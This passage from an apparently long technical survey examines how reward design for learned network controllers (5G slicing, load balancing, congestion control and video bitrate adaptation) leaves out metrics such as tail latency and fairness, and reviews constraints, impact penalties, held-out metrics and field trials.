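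The study traced the long delay tails it found to late feedback rather than to the reward. In these networks, an action's effects appear in the measurements only after an unpredictable lag, so a learning algorithm can credit the wrong action. Wu and colleagues trained three standard algorithms with and without a correction that estimates this lag and matches each reward to an earlier action. Only the corrected versions kept latency in the low-latency slice below 1 millisecond more than 99.9% of the time. The uncorrected versions had heavy tails with the same reward, so a long tail alone does not show that a reward leaves out slow packets.

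Clipping a score can bring the flat region back. Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, trained a slicing controller on an open-source 5G testbed with up to 12 simulated phones. The reward adds a score for each of the three slices, and the score for the low-latency slice is

max(−1, min(0, (target − mean delay) / target)).

The low-latency slice scores 0 when its mean delay is at or below the target of 500 milliseconds, and its score falls to −1 when the mean reaches twice the target. The score is clipped at −1, so mean delays of one second and five seconds score the same. Clipping keeps the three slices' scores on the same scale and makes training more stable, but once the mean has passed one second, the controller can take blocks from the low-latency slice without losing any reward.

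Barker and colleagues do not report that their controller got stuck in this way. After training, they examined the full distribution of packet delays. The trained controller delivered more low-latency packets quickly than four hand-designed allocation rules did, and at least one of those rules had a heavier tail. Here, a reward based on the mean was compatible with a shorter tail, as expected when giving a slice more blocks reduces both the mean and the tail. They did not train a controller on a percentile for comparison.

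### Different outcomes from the same weights

How a controller learns can also change who gets good service. *PandORA* (2024) tested 23 slicing controllers on Colosseum. The base station divided 50 blocks among three slices, each with two users. The reward was a weighted sum of broadband throughput and packets delivered to the sensor slice, minus a weighted term for the data waiting to be sent in the low-latency slice. The waiting data stood in for delay, because a base station cannot directly measure how long packets take to reach an application.

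| Controller | Broadband throughput | Sensor packets |
|---|---|---|
| Sets slices and scheduling, discount factor 0.5 | 4.168 Mbps | 16 |
| Sets slices only, discount factor 0.99 | 3.636 Mbps | 37 |

Both controllers used the same reward weights. The first did best for broadband and worst for sensors, while the second did best for sensors. The reward included both the broadband and sensor metrics, so the first controller's poor sensor result was not a side effect of leaving the sensor metric out. The controllers differed in both discount factor and available actions, so this comparison alone does not show which difference mattered more.

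The comparison is less useful for tail latency. The median amount of data waiting in the low-latency slice was zero under every controller in this test, and a median does not measure how long the slowest packets waited.

### Moving phones between cells

Load balancing concerns which base station serves each phone. A cell is the area that a base station or one of its antennas covers, and a handover moves a phone's connection from one cell to another. Under the usual rule, a phone switches cells when a neighbouring cell's signal has been stronger than the current cell's by a set margin for a set time. This rule doesn't depend on how busy the cells are, so a phone can end up in a crowded cell when a neighbour with a slightly weaker signal would serve it better.

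A load-balancing controller can change which cell a phone connects to by adding an offset to each cell's measured signal. Raising a cell's offset draws in phones near its edge, and lowering it moves them to neighbouring cells.

Researchers have not agreed on how to reward such a controller. *Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists earlier rewards based on the change in load, the inverse of the busiest cell's load and the change in overload among neighbouring cells. *Competitive Multi-Agent Load Balancing with Adaptive Policies in Wireless Networks* (2021) notes that a well-known reward based on throughput omits latency and whether a phone has a working connection. An offset can attach a phone to a cell that then fails to serve it, so the paper adds a penalty for disconnected phones.

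Eskandarpour and Soleimani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS Aware Load Balancing*, include six metrics. Their simulation has three cells in a square kilometre and 45 moving phones. Once a second, the controller adjusts each cell's offset within a range of −6 to +6 decibels. The reward converts each metric to a score from 0 to 1, with higher always better, and adds the scores with these weights:

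| Metric | Weight |
|---|---|
| Throughput | 0.35 |
| Jain's fairness index | 0.20 |
| Latency | 0.20 |
| Packet loss | 0.10 |
| Jitter | 0.10 |
| Number of handovers | 0.05 |

A separate penalty discourages sudden changes in the offsets.

Eskandarpour and Soleimani describe a four-step procedure for choosing the weights:

1. Train a controller for each set of weights on a coarse grid, and evaluate it with several random seeds.
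2. Reject any controller with a mean latency above 25 milliseconds or a packet loss above 5%.
3. Reject any controller that another one dominates on the six metrics.
4. Choose the remaining controller whose six scores are closest to an ideal point, which combines the best score found for each metric.

This is more systematic than adjusting weights until a result looks acceptable, the practice that Hayes and colleagues criticise. But the last step can choose only among controllers produced by weighted sums. If a balanced outcome resembles the wide beam in the antenna example, no weights will select it in the first step, so it will be unavailable in the later ones. The latency limit also applies to the mean, so a controller that badly delays a few packets can still meet it.

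Over ten random seeds, the final controller averaged a fairness index of 0.987, compared with 0.958 for the usual handover rule. Its average throughput was 1.20 Gbps, compared with 1.13 Gbps, and its mean latency was 7.0 milliseconds, compared with 7.3.

These figures come from a custom Python simulator, which Eskandarpour and Soleimani acknowledge is neither a full 5G simulator nor a real network. The throughput looks unrealistically high. By the paper's formula for data rates, getting 1.20 Gbps from three 20 MHz cells would require signals more than a million times as strong as the interference and noise. The ranking of the controllers is probably more informative than the absolute numbers.

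### Removing the fairness term

Eskandarpour and Soleimani also retrained the controller without the fairness term. Throughput stayed about the same or rose slightly, but fairness became "much lower", and latency, packet loss and jitter got worse. They explain that the controller was rewarded less for spreading phones evenly, so some cells became overloaded.

This is a fairly direct test of an unscored side effect, because the two versions differ only in whether the reward includes fairness. But the results table uses words such as "higher" and "lower" instead of measurements, so readers cannot tell how large the changes were or how much they varied between training runs.

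Three other ablations gave all the metrics equal weights, doubled the handover penalty or removed the penalty for sudden changes in the offsets. All three also lowered fairness and worsened latency, loss and jitter. Removing the fairness term stands out only because fairness fell further. Any change in the weights would probably have caused some decline, since Eskandarpour and Soleimani had chosen the original weights for their balance across the same six metrics.

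The worse latency and packet loss are surprising because both were still in the reward. If throughput barely changed while latency, loss and jitter got worse, the retrained controller probably scored lower on its own reward than the original controller would have, which would mean the optimisation had not succeeded. Either the small gain in throughput outweighed the worse latency and packet loss, or training without the fairness term produced a worse policy. In the second case, the fairness term was useful partly as a guide for training, perhaps because uneven load affects the fairness index before it causes long queues and lost packets.

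The missing numbers are also needed to judge whether the retrained controller does harm. Replacing the usual handover rule with it would make sharing worse if fairness fell below that rule's 0.958. If fairness stayed above 0.958, the controller would still be an improvement, but a smaller one.

In the slicing study, Tehrani and Alsoliman's reward includes mean delay but not how much delay varies between packets. In the load-balancing study, Eskandarpour and Soleimani remove fairness from the reward entirely. The remaining terms protect fairness only when an overloaded cell causes delay or loss, so the controller has no incentive to correct an uneven split that causes neither. The load-balancing study isolates its omission better, because the slicing study also changes the target, but only the slicing study reports the size of the effect.

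### Fairness between cells and between users

Eskandarpour and Soleimani measure fairness mainly between cells, by applying Jain's index to each cell's total throughput. Equal totals can hide large differences between users. Suppose three cells have 30, 10 and 5 phones, and each cell carries 300 Mbps, divided equally among its phones. The index between cells is 1, but phones in the three cells get 10, 30 and 60 Mbps, and the index for all 45 phones is only 0.60.

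In one simulation with 45 phones, the study also calculated the index between users, which averaged about 0.92. This is lower than the 0.987 between cells in the main results but still indicates fairly even sharing. The ablation table has only one fairness entry, so it does not separate the effect on cells from the effect on individual users.

*Multi-agent Attention Actor-Critic Algorithm for Load Balancing in Cellular Networks* (2023) uses a reward that measures users directly:

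reward = average throughput + lowest throughput − spread between users.

If the spread is the standard deviation, aiming the antenna at one phone in the earlier example scores 5 + 0 − 5 = 0, while the wide beam scores 4 + 4 − 0 = 8. The wide beam therefore scores highest under this reward, which it cannot do under any weighted sum of the two phones' throughputs. The formula is linear in its three terms, but the lowest throughput and the spread are nonlinear functions of the individual throughputs.

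## Trials of constraints, vector rewards and adjustable weights

Eskandarpour and Soleimani trained a controller for every set of weights on a grid because they could not say in advance how much weight to give fairness relative to delay. Operators often find it easier to set limits, such as a maximum mean delay of 5 milliseconds. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from such limits and finds the weights during training. Other methods train a single policy for many sets of weights, so operators can choose the weights after training.

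### Limits that set the weights

Suppose a controller should make one average return, V₀, as large as possible while keeping others, V₁, V₂ and so on, at or above the limits c₁, c₂ and so on. The usual method gives each limit a number λᵢ ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything into the Lagrangian:

L = V₀ + λ₁(V₁ − c₁) + λ₂(V₂ − c₂) + …

While the multipliers are fixed, the terms −λᵢcᵢ are constants and cannot change which policy is best. Training therefore maximises

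V₀ + λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + …,

which is a weighted sum with weights of 1, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The difference from an ordinary reward is that the multipliers change during training:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(Vᵢ − cᵢ)),

where η is a step size. If Vᵢ is below its limit, its weight rises, and if Vᵢ is above the limit, its weight falls. An upper limit, such as one on delay, works the same way with the sign reversed.

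In the antenna example, suppose the operator wants as much throughput as possible for the first phone, provided that the second averages at least 4 Mbps. With a multiplier λ on this limit, aiming at the first phone scores 10 − 4λ, aiming at the second scores 6λ, and the wide beam scores 4. One of the first two always scores at least 6, so the wide beam never scores highest, although it meets the limit exactly. If the multiplier changes after every call, it rises when the antenna aims at the first phone and falls when it aims at the second. The controller ends up switching between the two phones and serves the second in 40% of calls. The averages are 6 and 4 Mbps, which satisfies the limit and gives the first phone more than the wide beam would. But the second phone gets nothing in 60% of calls.

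As in the Nash welfare example, fixing the weights at their final values would not preserve this result, because the two aimed settings would tie.

A constraint also protects a metric only up to its limit. If the second phone's average throughput stays above 4 Mbps, the constraint's multiplier falls to zero and that throughput then has no influence on training. A metric the designer forgot never gets a multiplier at all. Designers can include metrics that are usually left out, as *Task-Specific Sharpness-Aware O-RAN Resource Management using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lotfi, Rajoli and Afghah, 2025) does with the delay of the worst-served user, but someone has to think of them first. Strict priorities don't protect forgotten metrics either. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that maximise a first reward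 and then a second without giving up any of the first, but the designer has to specify both rewards.

### A delay limit on a shared radio channel

*QoS-Aware State-Augmented Learnable Algorithm for Wireless Coexistence Parameter Management* (Fasihi and Mark, 2025) compares fixed weights with multipliers in a simulation of 5G and Wi-Fi transmitters sharing an unlicensed channel. Each transmitter waits a random time before sending, and the controller sets the maximum wait for high-priority and low-priority traffic. The controller should divide airtime equally between the two classes, as measured by Jain's index, while keeping the high-priority transmitter's average delay in getting onto the channel below 2 milliseconds.

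The fixed-weight reward was

(1 − α) × fairness + α × (1 − delay / maximum delay).

With α at 0.5, the controller exceeded the delay limit as more low-priority transmitters joined, but at 0.7 or 0.9 it kept the delay below or close to the limit. A weighted sum could therefore control the delay, but only with a weight that suited a crowded channel.

With 25 low-priority transmitters present, an ordinary Lagrangian method met the limit on average but often broke it. The 95th percentile of delay was well above 2 milliseconds. The theory behind such methods guarantees only that the limit is met on average over the long run.

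Fasihi and Mark addressed this by making the multiplier one of the policy's inputs. Each training episode uses a randomly chosen multiplier, so the policy learns how to act whatever the multiplier's value. In use, a simple rule updates the multiplier every 12.5 milliseconds from the latest delays, and the policy responds without further training. This brought the 95th-percentile delay below 2 milliseconds.

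The method works only if someone can still measure the delay after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) makes a similar point about policies with nonlinear utilities, which need a record of past rewards to choose well. A base station can usually measure the delay, but a sender that wanted to limit its harm to other flows could not measure that harm.

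The improved percentile is also weaker evidence about slow packets than it seems. The study calculates it from delays smoothed by averaging the last few values, which can hide a single long wait.

The reward has an odd feature too. To stop the controller from being overcautious when the channel is quiet, Fasihi and Mark subtract a penalty when delay falls *below* the limit. With a 2-millisecond limit, the printed formula is

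fairness − 1.5 × max(0, (2 − delay) / 2).

A perfectly equal split with a delay of 1 millisecond scores 0.25, while an unequal split with a fairness index of 0.6 and a delay of 2 milliseconds scores 0.6. When the multiplier is zero, the second outcome earns the higher reward even though it is worse on both metrics. The penalty presumably helps because low delay for one class usually means worse service for the other, but it assumes that this conflict always exists.

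The fairness index compares only the two priority classes, not Wi-Fi and 5G, so a split that favoured one technology could still score well.

### Overriding unsafe choices

A controller can meet a limit on average latency even if latency is sometimes too high. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) therefore sets two kinds of limit on latency in a simulated mobile network. A cumulative limit applies to the average over a long run, and an instantaneous limit applies to every decision. The controller divides a base station's capacity among slices for video, voice and virtual-reality games, and makes a new decision every 100 one-millisecond scheduling slots.

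The reward handles the cumulative limit. Half of it pays for leaving capacity unused, and the other half adds a smooth score for each slice that drops as its average latency approaches the limit. The instantaneous limit has a separate safety layer:

1. The policy proposes a division of capacity.
2. A second model, trained on past decisions, predicts the latency that would result.
3. If the prediction is within the limit, the proposal goes ahead.
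4. If not, the safety layer considers the divisions that it predicts will meet the limit and picks the one closest to the proposal.

Nagib and colleagues trained the controllers with a limit of 10 milliseconds for the game slice, then tested them with familiar or unfamiliar traffic and with the limit either unchanged or cut to 5 milliseconds. Compared with the baselines, SafeSlice reduced average latency by up to 83%, violations of the instantaneous limit by up to 93% and capacity use by up to 22%.

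These figures are best cases and do not all come from the same comparison. One baseline had the same learning algorithm and reward as SafeSlice but no safety layer. It used less capacity than SafeSlice, so the 22% saving must be relative to the other baseline, a Lagrangian method. That method kept violations low only in familiar conditions, but it used a different learning algorithm from SafeSlice, so its weaker results may not be due to the multipliers.

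The baseline without the safety layer is more informative, because it is effectively an ablation. It broke the cumulative limit in all four kinds of test, although latency made up half of its reward. Nagib and colleagues conclude that putting constraints into a summed reward is not enough. This slightly overstates their evidence, because they report only equal weights for latency and capacity, and Fasihi and Mark's results show that the choice of weight can matter a lot. Still, a designer would have to find a better weight in advance, whereas the safety layer can apply a new limit without retraining.

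The layer depends on accurate latency predictions. On test data, the typical error was 4.42 on a latency scale of 0 to 50, which is large beside a limit of 5 milliseconds. SafeSlice had more violations under the stricter limit. But Nagib and colleagues say a perfect predictor would have performed about the same, though they omit the figure for lack of space.

"Instantaneous" here means averaged over all of a slice's users during one decision period. That average can look acceptable even when a few packets are very slow or one player is badly served. The safety layer may also have to take capacity from voice or video to give games more, but the reported results cover only the game slice's latency and total capacity use, not how voice and video users fared. The reward included their latency, but the safety layer changes the policy's decision after the policy has taken that latency into account.

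### One policy for many weights

A controller trained on fixed weights needs retraining when priorities change. The alternative is to give the policy the weights as an extra input, vary them during training, and use the same weights to calculate the reward.

Ma, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective Congestion Control*, did this for a sender called MOCC. Its reward is

w₁ × throughput / capacity + w₂ × lowest latency / latency + w₃ × (1 − loss),

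with positive weights that add up to 1. Training on every possible combination would never end, so they chose 36, spaced a tenth apart. They first trained on three of these for several hours. They then cycled through all 36, moving between neighbouring combinations and training for only a few steps on each, since similar weights should call for similar behaviour. Using 171 combinations took 28 hours instead of 5 and gave about the same quality.

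Ma and colleagues tested MOCC with 100 sets of weights under 10 network conditions. It generally earned higher rewards than the alternatives, including a collection of ten Aurora models trained for different priorities. It adapted to new weights in 45 training iterations, compared with 639 for Aurora. While adapting, MOCC kept more than 95% of its reward on an earlier task, whereas Aurora's reward fell from 916 to 156.

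MOCC's reward leaves out fairness, but Ma and colleagues measured it. Three MOCC flows with the same weights shared a 12 Mbps link about equally, and MOCC's fairness index was generally higher than those of the other algorithms tested. This is surprising because Liao and colleagues found that Aurora flows starved each other, and MOCC observes the same three statistics as Aurora and changes its rate in the same way.

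Ma and colleagues explain that flows with a common objective are guaranteed to reach stable rates. The guarantee comes from online convex optimisation theory, which does not describe a trained neural network, and Aurora flows also have a common objective. The test conditions may matter more. The Aurora link was almost seven times as fast as the MOCC link, and its buffer held eight times the data in transit, while the MOCC link's buffer held only as much as was in transit. MOCC's result on an unscored metric is good, but nothing in the method ensures that it would hold elsewhere.

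Adjustable weights also introduce a new source of unfairness. When two MOCC flows shared a link, the one with more weight on throughput took more of it. On a 20 Mbps link, the ratio between their shares ranged from 0.43 to 2.04. Neither flow came close to starvation, but an application could get a larger share by putting more weight on throughput. A MOCC flow that favoured throughput was also more aggressive towards CUBIC than one that favoured latency.

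In *From Intents to Actions*, Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) trained a policy of this kind at the network equipment maker Ericsson. It makes a much faster decision, choosing before each transmission how densely a base station packs data into the radio signal. Dense packing carries more data but fails more often, and a failed packet has to be sent again. The reward has two parts, the data delivered and the radio resources used, with weights of ω and 1 − ω. The training method replays each stored transmission under many weights, so experience gathered with one set also improves the policy for others.

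| Weight on data delivered (ω) | Behaviour in simulation |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | Almost no failed transmissions, low throughput |
| 0.34 | Highest throughput |
| 0.5 | Most data per unit of radio resource |
| Near 1 | About 60% of transmissions fail |

The last row comes close to a controlled demonstration of an unscored side effect, because the policy and the network are otherwise the same in every row. With ω near 1, resource use has almost no weight, so a failed attempt barely lowers the reward as long as a later one succeeds. Throughput is also lower at that extreme, because the reward counts data per packet, and resending packets takes time and capacity.

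In the full system, a second program adjusts the weights once a second to meet the operator's goals. One goal was to maximise throughput while delivering 99.99% of packets for a high-reliability service. Reliability is not one of the two rewards, but the program could measure it and move ω towards zero for that service. Reliability exceeded the target during 94% of a two-minute simulation. The advantage over fixed weights is that an operator can name a new metric after training, but someone still has to name it and the available weights have to affect it.

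A language model translates the operator's written goals into limits and can relax a limit that seems impossible to meet. In a test with a target of 7 Mbps per streaming user, relaxing the target for users with poor signals raised the cell's total throughput by 4.79%. The gain came from moving capacity to users with better signals, as in the airtime example. Relaxing the target followed the operator's instructions, which asked for 7 Mbps only "whenever possible". But the operator cannot tell from the total how much throughput the users with poor signals lost.

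Ambadkar and colleagues found that policies that take weights as input may ignore changes in the weights and always behave in the same safe, average way. Their remedy penalises a policy whose actions change too little, or too much, for a given change in the weights. An operator can check for the problem by changing the weights and seeing whether the results change.

### Penalising impact in general

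Impact penalties are meant to work without a list of unwanted side effects. They penalize change itself, on the premise that a controller should leave its surroundings alone unless its task requires otherwise. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, calculate such a penalty directly from the observed state, without using the task or asking people which changes are bad.

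In a potential-based reward, every state has a number, called its potential, and the reward for each step is the change in that number. If the potential falls as the state moves further from some baseline, a harmful step loses points and undoing it earns them back. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final potential minus the initial one, so a controller cannot gain by repeatedly causing damage and repairing it.

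One of the test tasks is a small grid with doors. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reuses the tasks and describes three ways to reach the goal in this one. Going around takes 10 moves, going through and leaving the doors open takes 6, and going through and closing them takes 8. A reward that counts only moves favours leaving the doors open. If an open door lowers the potential by 10, closing the doors becomes the best choice.

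Vamplew and colleagues keep the impact score separate from the task reward. In the version that Smith and colleagues used for comparison, the agent finds the actions that keep impact within a threshold, then picks the best of these for the task. To test whether the penalty produces the behaviour people wanted, the agents were judged by a performance score they never received. In these tasks that score is a weighted combination of the task and impact rewards, so it is a better test of how the agent balances the two than of whether the penalty catches harm that nobody foresaw.

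A summed reward can be sensitive to the weight on its penalty. In a task that involved pushing a box without trapping it in a corner, Smith and colleagues found that a plain sum of the task reward and the impact penalty averaged about −15 during training. Making the penalty ten times as large made no difference, but making it a hundred times as large raised the score to 10.9, about the same as the threshold method. A general penalty removes the need to list metrics but still needs a weight or a threshold. Vamplew and colleagues also found that noisy estimates interfere with this kind of action selection, which would matter in a network, where measurements are usually noisy.

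Another penalty, attainable utility preservation, looks at what an agent could still achieve after an action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives it as

penalty = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, a₀)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a₀)| + …,

where Qᵢ is the return the agent could get on an auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations: someone has to compute every Qᵢ, there is no principled way to choose the weight on the penalty, and nothing guarantees how often harm will occur.

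None of the network controllers described so far uses a general impact penalty. Eskandarpour and Soleimani's penalty for sudden changes in the offsets resembles one, but it discourages changes to the controller's own settings, regardless of their effect on users.

The airtime example suggests why the idea would be difficult to transfer. Moving from an equal division of airtime to serving only the nearby phone changes the two throughputs from 5 and 1 Mbps to 10 and 0, a total change of 6, and moving back changes them by the same amount. A penalty on distance from the starting state therefore protects whichever division came first, fair or not. Counting only losses makes the problem worse, because cutting off the distant phone loses it 1 Mbps, while restoring its service loses the nearby phone 5.

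Attainable utility has a different weakness here. A base station can give all the airtime to any phone in the next moment, so starving a phone now hardly changes what the station could achieve for it later, and the penalty would be close to zero.

The baseline also matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) notes that comparing with the starting state can penalise an agent for changes it did not cause, and instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The same problem arises in networks, where traffic changes all day even if the controller does nothing. For a sender, doing nothing could mean keeping its current rate or sending no packets. If it means sending no packets, a new flow that takes its fair half of a link counts as having a large impact on the existing flow.

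McIlraith and colleagues (2022) take a more direct approach and add the expected future returns of others to the agent's reward. Astraea's shared reward does something similar during training, when the simulator has data on every flow. But this protects other users only from the effects included in the estimate of their returns, so designers must still list those effects.

### Measuring what the reward leaves out

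The easiest check is to measure held-out metrics, which are metrics that never enter the reward. This requires no new training method and often no new experiment, because a simulator that calculates mean delay already has the delay of every packet.

The four network controllers in the trials above differ in what their papers report beyond the training goals.

| Study | Covered by the reward or limits | Also reported |
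|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Throughput, latency, loss | Fairness between flows, effect on CUBIC |
| Fasihi and Mark | Airtime fairness, delay | Collision rate, airtime efficiency |
| Demirel and colleagues | Data delivered, resources used | Share of failed transmissions |
| Nagib and colleagues | Slice latency, capacity used | Nothing further |

Three of the four papers report at least one held-out metric, but only Ma and colleagues use one to examine how other traffic fares. Fasihi and Mark plot the high-priority transmitter's collision rate and airtime efficiency but comment only on delay and fairness. The reward in the Ericsson study partly scores failed transmissions, since each one uses resources without delivering data. The four papers were chosen for their methods, so this count does not show how common the practice is in network research.

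A held-out metric needs a baseline, such as its value for the controller being replaced or for copies of the new controller saved during training.

Designers also have to keep the metric out of decisions about the controller. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the best fairness index, they have optimised fairness by selection, and the index is no longer an independent check. They can still use it to choose, but they then need another metric, or new test conditions, to look for side effects.

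Someone also has to think of a held-out metric, but can do so after training. If the test records include each packet's delay and each user's throughput, not just the averages, an operator who later hears complaints about frozen video calls can calculate a percentile that the original evaluation left out.

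## Evidence from deployed video streaming

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulators or small test networks, but streaming companies have tried new controllers on millions of real viewers. These controllers choose the picture quality of a video while it downloads.

### How a player chooses each chunk

A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores several versions of each chunk. A version with a higher bitrate, meaning more data per second of video, usually looks better but takes longer to download. The player holds downloaded chunks in a buffer until it shows them, and the video stalls if the buffer empties before the next chunk arrives. An adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses which version of each chunk to download, usually based on recent download speeds and the amount of video in the buffer.

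The usual reward for a chunk is

quality − μ × stall time − λ × change in quality since the last chunk.

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) set μ to 100 and λ to 1 in *Learning in situ*, the first version of a paper on Stanford's Puffer experiment. They measured quality in decibels, based on how closely the compressed picture matches the original. Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video and the last chunk had a quality of 15 dB. If the next chunk has a quality of 17 dB but takes 3.1 seconds to arrive, it loses 10 points for the 0.1-second stall and 2 for the change in quality, so it scores 17 − 10 − 2 = 5. A 15 dB version that arrives in time scores 15, so the player should choose that one.

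Every term in this sum concerns one viewer, so the sum ignores the download's effect on other people on the same link, such as someone on a video call in the next room. *Sammy* (2023), a paper on smoothing video traffic, describes the bitrate algorithm as optimising a single session and leaving congestion control to share bandwidth between sessions. But the bitrate algorithm still determines how much data there is to send.

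### Facebook's worldwide test

The two best-known field tests of learned bitrate control date from 2019. For one of them, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller for Facebook's web player on more than 100,000 recorded sessions. Its reward was

w₁ × bitrate^v₁ − w₂ × (stall time)^v₂ + w₃ × (1 if the video stalled, otherwise 0),

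where w₃ has to be negative to discourage stalls. Unlike the usual sum, it has no term for changes in quality.

The team wanted higher quality and fewer stalls than the existing algorithm delivered, but that goal does not determine the five numbers in the formula. They searched for them with constrained Bayesian optimisation:

1. Train a controller for each of 64 random sets of numbers, and measure its average quality and stall rate on recorded sessions kept out of training.
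2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both outcomes for untried sets, along with how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Use the model to pick new sets that should improve quality while making stalls at most 5% worse than under the existing algorithm.
4. Train controllers on those sets, update the model and repeat.

Within three rounds, the search found several sets that beat the existing algorithm on both outcomes in simulation. Unlike the Lagrangian methods described earlier, this search trains a new controller for every set.

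Before deployment, the team replaced the neural network with a formula that engineers could check:

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × video in the buffer + c.

The values of a, b and c were chosen to minimise the average squared difference from the network's intended bitrates, a criterion that did not include stalls. In simulation, this choice raised the mean stall rate by only 0.8% but its 95th percentile by 8.9%.

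The live test lasted a week and covered more than 30 million sessions. Average bitrate rose by 1.6%, the stall rate fell by 0.4% and watch time rose by 0.2%. On connections slower than 500 kbps, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. Yan and colleagues note that the overall change in stalls was within statistical noise.

Watch time was not part of the reward, so its rise is modest evidence that the controller did not annoy viewers in some way the reward did not measure. Mao and colleagues do not report live figures for the worst stalls, changes in quality or other people's traffic.

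### The Puffer experiment

Puffer is a free website that streams live television and randomly assigns each session to a bitrate algorithm without telling the viewer which one. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020), the final version of the study, reports that the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users in about a year. The main comparison used 637,189 streams.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) | Variation in quality (dB) |
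|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Hand-designed planner, learned predictions | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC-HM | Hand-designed planner, simple predictions | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| BBA | Simple rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve | Reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious planner, simple predictions | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

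Poor predictions can hurt viewers even when the reward is unchanged. Fugu, MPC-HM and RobustMPC-HM all maximise the same summed reward, but MPC-HM stalled almost twice as much as the other two. A version of Fugu trained on an emulated network also used that reward, but performed far worse on the real site than every other algorithm.

Pensieve, the only algorithm compared whose neural network makes the decisions itself, did not clearly beat the simple buffer rule. Its reward uses bitrate as a stand-in for picture quality, but in the 2019 analysis Pensieve had the second-highest bitrate and the second-lowest picture quality. The slice controller trained on mean delay showed a similar mismatch. The reward may not fully explain Pensieve's result, because the other algorithms also received the picture quality of each available version and Pensieve did not.

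Differences in stalling took a lot of data to detect, partly because only 3% of streams stalled. Yan and colleagues calculated that telling apart two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of streamed video. Even a year of video per algorithm would not reliably reveal a 20% improvement in stalling. A trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm that the reward left out.

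Viewers assigned to Fugu stayed 5 to 9% longer on average. The whole difference came from people who streamed for more than three hours. Yan and colleagues say they do not fully understand it.

### More recent trials

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with about 400 million daily users, has since tested whether the usual summed score predicts what viewers do. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares Kuaishou's existing algorithm with one version that favoured picture quality and another that favoured fewer stalls. Over five days, the version that favoured fewer stalls had the highest summed score, but watch time did not differ significantly among the three. They differed by only about 0.5% in quality and 2% in stall time, so viewers may have had little to notice.

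The LingXi system replaces the fixed trade-off with a prediction of whether each viewer will leave. Once a viewer has had enough stalls to learn from, LingXi simulates future playback under different settings and picks the one with the lowest predicted exit rate. In the live trial, it adjusted one setting, β, in a hand-designed algorithm. The player picks the highest bitrate whose predicted download time is less than β times the seconds of video in the buffer. With 6 seconds buffered, lowering β from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the limit on download time from 5.4 seconds to 3.

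The trial covered 8% of Kuaishou's traffic for five days before LingXi was switched on and five days after. Watch time rose by 0.15%, bitrate rose by 0.10% and stall time fell by 1.3%. Viewers with less than 2 Mbps of bandwidth had up to 15% less stalling.

An exit rate misses annoyance that doesn't make the viewer leave. LingXi gives a lower β to people who leave after stalls and a higher one to people who keep watching, so patient viewers face a higher risk of stalls. The reported averages do not show whether these viewers had more of them.

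*ReForge* (2026) uses language models to revise readable bitrate rules as networks change. In an ordinary browser player, with download speeds that followed recorded traces, playback stalled for 0.7 seconds per episode under its rules, compared with 1.9 under RobustMPC. The test used real software but was not a field trial, and it still ranked algorithms by their mean summed score. Recorded traces also don't respond to the player, so the test could not show whether its requests would slow other people's connections.

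### Why randomising by session hides harm to others

Field trials do include other users, but random assignment can hide a new controller's effects on them. If the controller takes capacity from other users, some of them will be in the comparison group, and their worse results will make the new controller look better. Others will be using the new controller too, and harm that falls equally on both groups won't appear in the difference between them. People who use a different service are in neither group, so the trial collects no data on them.

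*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three quantities. When a fraction p of traffic uses the new algorithm, let T(p) be the average outcome for sessions using it and C(p) the average for sessions using the old one.

- **Result of the trial:** T(p) − C(p).
- **Total effect:** T(1) − C(0), the change if everyone switches.
- **Spillover:** C(p) − C(0), the effect on those who have not switched.

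Suppose ten file transfers use a 10 Gbps link that divides its bandwidth equally among connections, and the new algorithm opens two connections instead of one.

| Transfers using two connections | Throughput of each (Gbps) | Throughput of each other transfer (Gbps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – |

In a trial with half the transfers in each group, those using two connections would get twice the throughput of those using one. However, the total effect of switching every transfer to two connections is zero, and the spillover onto transfers still using one is a loss of 0.33 Gbps. When Spang and colleagues ran such transfers in a laboratory, switching all ten to two connections left throughput unchanged and tripled the share of data that had to be sent again.

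Netflix had two similar, regularly congested links to the same internet provider. For five days, it capped the bitrate of 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other. Within each link, capped sessions had about 5% lower throughput than uncapped ones, so an ordinary trial would have suggested that capping made congestion worse. But comparing the two links showed that capping most sessions raised those sessions' throughput by 12%. The few uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link gained 16%, because the capped sessions sharing the link sent less data.

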